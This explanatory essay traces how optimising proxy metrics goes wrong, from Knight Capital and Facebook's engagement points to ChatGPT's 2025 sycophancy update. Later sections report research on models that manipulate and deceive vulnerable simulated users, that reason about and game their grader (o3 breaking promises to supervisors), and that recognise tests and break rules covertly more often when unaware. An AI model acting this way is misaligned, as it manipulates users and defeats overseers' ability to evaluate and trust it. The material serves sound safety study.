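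Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could send wrong orders. After the 2012 failure, it paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, limits and emergency procedures. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the 2012 losses had brought the company to the edge of bankruptcy.

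### Staged release and a practised shutdown

Knight installed its new code in stages, although people often cite its failure as a reason to release software that way. The new function had no real orders to handle until the exchange's programme opened, when all eight servers went live together. A stage is useful only if the new system does its real job on a small scale and somebody compares the results before expanding it.

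Kuaishou's 2025 test of its video recommender was closer to this. The company let the new model handle every request for a small share of traffic, and that was how it discovered the sharp drop in views of new videos. A developer releasing an AI agent could likewise give a few customers the full version, with every tool it will eventually have, rather than give everyone a restricted version that hides the problem.

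Knight's failed repair shows that returning to the previous version of a system is safe only if everything around it is also as it was. An older language model may never have been tested with the newer tools, instructions or permissions it is connected to. It is safer to cut off the system's access first and look for the cause afterwards. Staff need to know in advance who may do this without asking, and a developer can check whether they do by timing an unannounced drill.

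Some of this is harder with a general model. Knight's router had a correct number of shares to trade, so a program could have detected the error within seconds. An agent that writes software or answers patients' questions has no such number, so its developer may have to set cruder limits, such as caps on spending or on files deleted per hour. Stopping the system can also do harm when hospitals or businesses depend on it, which makes staff hesitate. Knight's staff left the router connected for 45 minutes even though customers could have sent their orders to another broker that morning.

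## Facebook's engagement metrics and ChatGPT's flattery

A company that trains a system on people's reactions can do harm while its main metrics improve, whereas Knight Capital lost money within minutes of its mistake. Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to reward conversation, and within a year its researchers warned that the change was rewarding anger. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model flattered them. At both companies, test results were favourable but some employees had doubts.

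### Points for likes, reactions and comments

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and wrote fewer posts of their own. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He said this would be better for people's well-being than passively watching videos, and predicted that users would spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in internal documents that the company also made the change because it feared people would eventually stop using Facebook.

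Staff had just over a month to decide what each interaction was worth, as Rachel Metz of CNN recounts in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post after getting each kind of response. The scale for early 2018 was:

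- a like: 1 point
- an emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text: 5 points
- an RSVP to an event: 15 points
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare: 30 points

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, roughly five words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

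Suppose a wedding photo gets 40 likes and four long comments, all from friends whose points count in full. It earns 40 + 4 × 30 = 160 points. A political post with 10 likes and 20 long comments, all from strangers, earns more, 0.3 × (10 + 600) = 183 points, even though the formula counts strangers' points at only 30% of their value. The formula also gave a six-word insult as many points as six kind words, while "Congratulations!" was too short to count as significant.

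### What Facebook's researchers found

Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using the site each day. There was much less evidence that it had improved well-being. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review by platform staff and academics, cites a Facebook survey of 100,000 people. The survey found no difference in general well-being between users of the new feed and a holdout group that the company had kept on the old one for six months.

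That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive articles were the ones that spread. BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic, so he had a motive to criticise the change. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

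Political parties told Facebook they had adapted to its new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. A party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame the algorithm, but the parties describe a response that the point system would encourage.

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a term in the ranking formula that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this term reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for political and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing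 the idea, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Facebook had introduced meaningful social interactions (MSI) as a proxy for healthy social contact. By 2020, managers were resisting changes that might lower MSI, even when those changes were meant to make social contact healthier. An internal plan for a related safety experiment also listed "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" among the results to evaluate.

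Facebook did change some weights. It cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 announced that it would reduce it to zero. According to the July proposal, staff had consulted the communications team on whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

### A model of posts that users called bad for the world

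In 2020 Facebook also tried a method close to the reward-model stage of RLHF. It asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with very large audiences were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers for other posts and moved the worst ones down the feed. Input's *Facebook could make a nicer news feed but it would hurt revenue*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the first version reduced the visibility of harmful posts but made people open Facebook less often. The company then switched to a version that demoted more posts, each by a smaller amount. SFist's *Facebook Grapples With How Misinformation and Hate Speech Are Very Profitable* (2020) quotes the internal verdict on the first version: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

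So Facebook had a working model of users' explicit judgments and chose to give it less influence. But those judgments were less neutral than they sound. Former employees cited by Cunningham and colleagues said the company picked the "good for the world" question because its answers matched existing measures of misinformation. Platform staff also told the reviewers that people often answer quite differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world.

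The drop in visits may not have lasted either. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the early effect later reversed. When Facebook removed some quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users, they saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group.

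However, improving a feed may reduce advertising revenue. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen people for six weeks. Those people spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), and saw and clicked on fewer adverts. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts attract attention by making people curious, which doesn't mean people are glad to have read them. Perhaps the lost time would have returned after a few more months, as it did at YouTube, but a manager could not have known that when deciding whether to launch the change.

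### What happened when researchers switched ranking off

If engagement ranking makes people more hostile to their opponents, a chronological feed should make them less hostile. Researchers working with Meta tested this during the 2020 US election. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that they expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation over political issues.

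Over three months, people with chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, but their polarisation did not measurably change. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* describes a second experiment, which cut posts from like-minded sources by a third for more than 23,000 people. Another experiment removed reshared posts. Neither reduced polarisation. Stray and colleagues also cite a later study by Gauthier and colleagues, which switched people on X between ranked and chronological feeds and found mixed effects on political opinions and no effect on how people felt about the other party.

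These results are strong evidence that a few months of engagement ranking does not, by itself, make the average user much more polarised. Part of the explanation may be that a chronological feed removes useful ranking rules along with harmful ones. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which kept each platform's ranking but altered its results, did reduce polarisation slightly.

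The experiments also could not test the Polish party's complaint. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts will spread, and that this changes what they post and so what everyone can read. A party that has learned to attack its opponents won't stop just because a small share of its audience now sees posts in time order. Both groups in the experiment read posts from the same supply, so comparing them can't reveal a change in that supply. Much of the evidence for such a change comes from internal reports of what parties and publishers said. The toxicity experiment adds firmer evidence, because people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones.

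Facebook had run its own version of this test in February 2018, when it turned off almost all News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. They engaged less and hid 50% more posts, but Facebook made more money as they scrolled, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Engagement and revenue can move in opposite directions, at least for a while. Facebook's reluctance to lose engagement therefore makes more sense if it feared losing users later than if it wanted to protect that month's advertising income.

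### Whether people wanted what Twitter showed them

A feed can fail to give people what they want without polarising them. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, almost nobody had compared a real platform's ranking with its users' stated preferences. The 806 participants, all active US users, took part 1,730 times in total. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the person and the ten latest from accounts they followed, then asked the person questions about those tweets.

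People rated how much they wanted to see political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower under engagement ranking than in a chronological feed. This gap is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a political tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated lower than one from the chronological feed in about 55% of comparisons. But the algorithm is meant to select tweets for each person, and on politics it did slightly worse than a feed that makes no selection. The political tweets it recommended also tended to leave people angry or sad.

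The natural remedy is to ask people what they think and train on their answers. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects such answers, so OpenAI's experience is a useful test of that remedy.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

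OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. The relative weights of these rewards shape the result, as they do in a feed. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included more recent data and changed how the model used memory of past conversations.

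Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company hasn't published the weights, but a simple version with invented numbers shows how this could happen:

total reward = main reward + w × predicted approval

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and each answer's total score is its main reward plus w times its approval score. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87 when w = 0.3, but the flattering one wins by 1.14 to 1.10 when w = 0.6. The flattering answer wins whenever w is above 0.5, even though the frank answer still scores 0.2 higher on the main reward.

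A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means that an answer went wrong. A thumbs-up is a less reliable sign of quality, since someone whose bad plan was praised may be happy with the answer. She may find out a year later that the advice was poor, but her rating won't reflect that. Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that platform surveys avoid some of this bias by asking a random sample of users about a random sample of posts.

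### Tests that passed and doubts that did not count

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also went through the safety evaluations that could block a launch, which mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The small group who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it.

Some expert testers who talked to GPT-4o said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in the model for some time, and its Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for flattery. Managers gave the good metrics more weight than the testers' vague unease.

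The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward used the same kind of data. Better ratings therefore mainly showed that training had worked, as with Kuaishou's offline scores.

An independent check for flattery is fairly easy to design. A tester can give the model 100 business plans twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If it praises 80 in the first case and 50 in the second, the difference of 30 measures how much it favours the user. The test doesn't need real users, and it would take hours rather than months.

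OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and said it might let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This is the reverse of the rule Zuckerberg applied in 2020, under which a loss of engagement could block a safety improvement. Outsiders can tell whether OpenAI keeps its commitment only if it publishes the test results and says when they have stopped a release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out that July to compare the company's statements with its actions, prompted by press reports that conversations with a chatbot had sent people "spiraling".

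### Whether Facebook's history could have prevented it

By April 2025, anyone at OpenAI could have read how Facebook's points system went wrong. Leaked documents had been in the press since 2021, and the review by Cunningham and colleagues had been public for over a year.

The best-known lesson from that record is that short tests miss harms that develop slowly, and OpenAI accepted that this lesson applied to its ChatGPT update. Its first statement said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But OpenAI probably didn't need a longer test to catch the problem with this update. Staff recognised it after watching the update in use for two days, so a two-week test could have revealed it if someone had been measuring flattery.

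A more useful lesson for that release was that people defend the metric they are rewarded for raising. Facebook put its metric first even though its researchers had written detailed memos about outrage, with data, whereas OpenAI's testers had only an impression. A developer who knew this history would have had good reason to decide before the A/B test what kind of objection could stop the launch, and who could make it.

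OpenAI corrected its mistake in days, while Facebook took more than two years to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Better intentions may be part of the reason, but ChatGPT's flattery was also much easier to see. Anyone can recognise a fawning answer by reading it, whereas no single post in a feed shows that a Polish party has changed its campaign. OpenAI could also remove the behaviour directly by restoring the old model, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. Facebook's ranking changed behaviour partly by influencing human publishers, over whom the company had little control.

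Facebook's experience is more relevant to milder flattery. Suppose a model flatters so slightly that testers don't object, but people come to rely on it for decisions they used to discuss with friends. OpenAI says it was slow to recognise how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. To detect this harm, a developer would need to leave a random group on an older model for months and ask both groups about their lives as well as their satisfaction. Even then, the effects would probably be hard to measure, because Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes on platforms usually move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

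Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. An average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest, and a model can learn to flatter only the users most susceptible to flattery.

The commercial pressure is better documented at Facebook. Meta has warned investors for years that lower engagement could seriously harm its revenue, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures without saying which ones. If they include how often people return, a flattering model could score better on that measure as well as on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rosenstein (2026), who helped create Facebook's like button, argues in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* that AI which does exactly what it is told will still serve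 whatever the economy rewards. The April update doesn't prove this, because OpenAI withdrew a model that its users appeared to like. A model that flattered less obviously and kept more subscribers would be a harder test.

### What the 2026 settlement cost Meta

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in California, Meta settled claims by nearly every US state that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The claims also covered the collection of data from children under 13. They did not concern political division, so the settlement does not address the anger that Facebook's researchers described. A federal judge approved the settlement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

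Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so the full amount equals about 31 days of revenue. Over ten years, the payments would average at most $1.7 billion a year. A safety measure that reduced revenue by 1% would cost about $2 billion a year, so a company that considered only these payments could still decide that late correction was cheaper.

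The required changes to the apps may matter more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes them. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must stop showing them like counts, offer them a non-personalised feed, and give an independent auditor extensive access to information.

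Making these protections the default matters because few people change their settings. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. However, hiding the counts may not help teenagers much. In an earlier Instagram study, it reduced reports of negative comparison with other people by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. The time limits address compulsive use more directly, and they also restrict time spent, which Meta's engagement metrics were designed to increase.

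## Systems that score better by changing or anticipating whoever scores them

Facebook's points system and the training behind the flattering ChatGPT update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, both rewarded something other than what people wanted. A better measure of what people want would not fully solve the problem, because a system can also raise its score by changing the people whose responses determine it. A viewer with one strong taste is easier to predict and please than a viewer with varied interests, so a recommender that collects rewards over many visits can raise its score by narrowing a viewer's interests.

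### Two visits by one viewer

Suppose an app earns one point whenever a viewer finishes a video. One viewer would finish a nature documentary with probability 0.6 and an angry political clip with probability 0.4. The documentary doesn't change her tastes, but the clip makes her want more, so on her next visit she would finish another angry political clip with probability 0.9.

| Plan | First visit | Second visit | Total |
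|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary both times | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Angry clip both times | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A short-sighted system, which maximises the reward from each visit separately, shows the documentary. A far-sighted system, which maximises the total, shows the clip, giving up 0.2 now to gain 0.3 later. Many systems discount later rewards by a factor γ, and the clip then wins only if

0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ

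which means γ must be above 2/3. A short-sighted system can still change her tastes by accident. If she had been 70% likely to finish the first clip, both systems would have shown it, but only the far-sighted one gains from the change itself.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse this behaviour with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's decisions to everything they affect. In the example, one path runs from the first video through the viewer's tastes to the second reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh also simulated a simple media recommender that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action. It learned to make recommendations that shifted the simulated users' preferences.

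They argue that remedies for similar kinds of tampering don't work for recommenders. An engineer can block a robot's access to the counter that records its points, but a recommender changes people by showing them things, which it has to do to recommend anything.

### How a short-sighted learner can find a long-term incentive

Most deployed recommenders predict only the immediate response, which ought to protect users from being manipulated to improve the score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this protection can disappear when engineers change the training process, even if the reward stays the same. They call an incentive hidden if pursuing it would improve the score but the learner doesn't act on it.

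In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero would be the best guess for each if guesses didn't affect the numbers. But if the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1 and the score is the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better. Guessing zero for both gives an average score of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Guessing just above 0.5 for the second number every round raises its average squared error to about 1.25 but cuts the first number's to zero from the next round on, so the total falls to about 1.25.

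Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, which pulls both guesses towards zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to guess above 0.5 has a lower error by the time of the comparison, so the process copies it. This can produce high failure rates, even though no learner's objective includes later rounds.

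In another test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round. A learner that is supposed to maximise only the present reward should never cooperate, but some did. This counts as a failure because it means the learner had found a long-term incentive it was supposed to ignore.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices could change users' interests or drive users away. Losing readers can help such a system, because the audience that remains after moderates leave is easier to predict. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Drift was already built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it.

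The researchers' remedy, context swapping, keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that a learner that changes its users doesn't get the resulting benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender.

Companies that choose between versions of a recommender with A/B tests may be doing something close to population-based training by hand. Each version keeps its own users for weeks, and the company keeps the version with the better figures. If one version makes its users easier to please, that counts as an improvement in the test. Reassigning users between versions every day would resemble context swapping, but the company would then learn even less about effects that take months.

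### Putting a price on changed tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried to measure changes in users' preferences before a recommender is deployed. They trained a model on users' past behaviour to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then judged the recommender's choices both by the preferences it would produce and by preferences it had not influenced, and penalised it for doing badly by the second standard.

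In the two-visit example, the plan with two angry clips scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by the viewer's original tastes, and the documentaries score 1.2. If the designer adds this score to the ordinary reward, the clips get 1.3 + 0.8 = 2.1 and the documentaries get 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4, so the far-sighted system no longer gains by shifting the viewer's tastes.

The table gives rewards for recommenders that Carroll and colleagues trained in simulation. "True" rewards are calculated from the simulated users' actual preferences, and "estimated" rewards from the predictive model, which is all a real company would have.

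| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty, true | Penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender produced | 6.40 | 5.48 | 6.49 | 5.78 |
| Those users started with | −1.24 | 5.61 | −0.80 | 4.94 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 | 1.48 | 4.41 |

Without the penalty, users ended up happy with recommendations they would have disliked earlier. The penalty removed most of this conflict and reduced the usual reward by 14%. The estimates also favoured the penalised version, but in one place they gave the unpenalised recommender a positive score when the true score was negative, so a company relying on them would have underestimated the harm.

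It is harder to choose which preferences to use for comparison. If the baseline is a person's starting preferences, every change looks suspicious, including learning to love opera. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Using the preferences a person would develop under random recommendations allows for some natural change, but months of a random feed would influence them too. Someone has to decide which influence is acceptable before the mathematics can enforce the distinction.

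### Evidence from real users

Feeds do change real people, as Piccardi et al. and Beknazar-Yuzbashev et al. found when they reduced exposure to hostile or toxic posts. Krueger et al. also cite research by Pennycook et al. in which reading a fake news story made people more likely to think it was accurate.

It is much harder to show that a live recommender learned to cause such changes because they raised its reward. The three studies of that mechanism all used simulated users, whose tastes change according to rules the programmer chose. They show that the incentive exists and that common algorithms can learn to act on it, but not how strong it is on a real platform, where jobs, friends and other apps also influence users' tastes.

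Kuaishou's 2025 reward for its video recommender gave the system little direct incentive to change what users want, because it scored each view separately. SaFRO's reward for video search depends partly on whether the user comes back. Critics of engagement ranking often want companies to optimise for longer-term value, with good reason, but a longer horizon also strengthens the system's incentive to change what users want. A company that lengthens the horizon therefore has a greater need to measure changes in users' preferences.

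An operator could check for lasting changes by running an A/B test for six months, then giving both groups the same feed for a week and comparing what they choose and how glad they are to have seen it. Any difference would come from what the two versions had done to their users. The comparison wouldn't show whether the system had learned to exploit the change, but a harmful shift is worth correcting either way.

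### Language models and the users who are easiest to influence

A chat model can influence the person rating it within a single conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings that resembled everyday uses. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

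A hypothetical example shows why training would produce such selective behaviour. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, and they give a thumbs-up to 90% of manipulative answers and 50% of honest ones. Other users approve of 20% and 60% respectively. Manipulating everyone would cut the overall approval rate from 59.8% to about 21%, while manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it to 60.6%. The average gain is tiny, but reinforcement learning adjusts the model on each conversation it samples, and manipulation raises approval by 40 percentage points in conversations with vulnerable users.

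An A/B test that measured approval would show this as a small improvement. A developer who read transcripts might also miss the problem, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. It would be better to look for groups of users whose ratings have risen unusually fast and read their conversations.

The users were simulated here too, so the 2% is an experimental setting, not an estimate of how many people a chatbot could manipulate. But the researchers' warning fits what OpenAI found with real thumbs-up ratings. A recommender could in principle treat susceptible viewers in the same selective way, and this would look normal because recommenders already personalise everything they show.

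### A model that reasons about its grader

A recommender can exploit its reward without representing it, because training keeps whatever has scored well. The data Kuaishou's engineers described were codes for videos and records of viewers' behaviour, and nothing in their reports suggests that the model could work out the reward formula. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text that discusses reinforcement learning, and some now reason about what an automatic grader will check.

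*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that pursues a high score and a model that does what its developers intend will both be honest.

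The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They described a world in which, for example, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A language model expanded this description into thousands of memos, articles and papers, and the researchers trained one copy of the model under study on them. They trained another copy to believe the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so neither copy could imitate an example. Both copies then did the same tasks.

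Models sometimes recognised a test when the prompt stated the grader's preference, so the team avoided that easier approach. The team also had to give the two parties opposite preferences. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. To check the paired method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

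They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job:

| Share of promises broken | Model believes the grader rewards completion | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

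The later version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. The 9% is therefore the striking result, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on whether it thought honesty would score well.

For their main coding measurements, Højmark and colleagues compare rates on a scale that doesn't squeeze together near 0% and 100%:

gap = logit(rate if the grader favours it) − logit(rate if the grader opposes it)

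where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ). Applied to the promises, the formula gives a gap of 0.75 for the earlier version and 4.2 for the later one. Across 14 coding tests involving harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the average gap in the grader's favour also tended to rise during training. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users, the leadership and EU law against each other without the grader, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

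These versions lacked the safety training that released models normally get, and the tests covered mostly coding, where graders are especially prominent. The effect may also depend on the model. In the forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, but it is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

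Interpretability has helped here in a way it hasn't for recommenders. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even without any mention of grading in the prompt or the model's written reasoning. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

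### Why varied training might matter

Training a model in one environment can reward many tricks that work only there. If a model trains for 1,000 episodes in a single environment, a trick specific to it and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can each get up to 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the episodes are split evenly across 100 environments, each specific trick gets at most ten chances, while the general habit can still get 1,000.

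*Physics of RL*, a forum post, develops this idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start of training, provided the environments are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. If the toy model is right, narrow optimisers have some protection because they do only one job, apart from their limited understanding of the world. A company that builds its recommender or fraud detector from a general language model may lose some of that protection, since the language model may already have learned to look for a grader.

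Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make arguments like this measurable. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The hope is to find and remove the pressure that spreads a bad trait, instead of punishing the behaviour after it appears. Punishing a reward-seeking model is risky because it may learn only that this particular grader penalises the behaviour.

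### Tests that the model recognises

The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Anthropic's figure for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was about 29% of transcripts (Institute for Security and Technology, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). The tests were different, so the two figures don't show a trend.

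The model's suspicion that it is being tested, present in 96% of tests, is alarming only if it is much less common in real jobs. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of real jobs, the suspicion would barely help it distinguish the two, but if it did so in only 5%, it could behave well in nearly every test and differently at work. Developers therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test both in tests and in real jobs.

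Models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The forum newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* describes an experiment on OpenAI models trained against scheming. When the researchers removed signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning, its rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such signs lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A developer who saw only the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the unaware model's rate by almost half.

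### Which lessons from narrow systems still hold

Amsterdam's Smart Check scored applicants the same way whether or not the result had consequences. Its trial run misled the city for other reasons, such as the small number of cases. If a model can recognise a trial, the results can mislead even with a million cases, so more testing of the same kind won't necessarily help. The flattery test has this weakness too, because a model could recognise the 100 invented business plans as a test. Real plans from past conversations, used with users' permission, would be harder to recognise.

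Random checks hold up better than predictable ones. Kuaishou's recommender learned to pass a predictable check on its video codes, and switching to a random check largely fixed the problem. A model that reasons about its grader has a similar incentive to behave well on all tasks if it can't predict which real ones a reviewer will examine. But that incentive lasts only while the model predicts more checks, so a developer can't stop checking after a year of good results. The Institute for Security and Technology also wants less reliance on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring.

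Checking a label against something it doesn't measure, as the health-score researchers did, is more important with a reward-seeking model. Such a model does what the grader rewards even when its reasoning acknowledges that the developers want something else, so a flaw in the grader can affect much more than the task where it first appeared.

A/B tests with live users are more realistic, but they are less trustworthy when the model can influence the users who rate it. A model that reasons about scoring may also guess what the company measures. A recommender can't optimize for a satisfaction survey that engineers have kept out of its training, but a chat model can infer that a survey probably follows the conversation. Outcomes that the model can't improve by talking are safer measures, such as whether its code still works a month later. Such outcomes are hard to find for advice about a divorce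 or an illness, where the user's opinion may be the only measure available.
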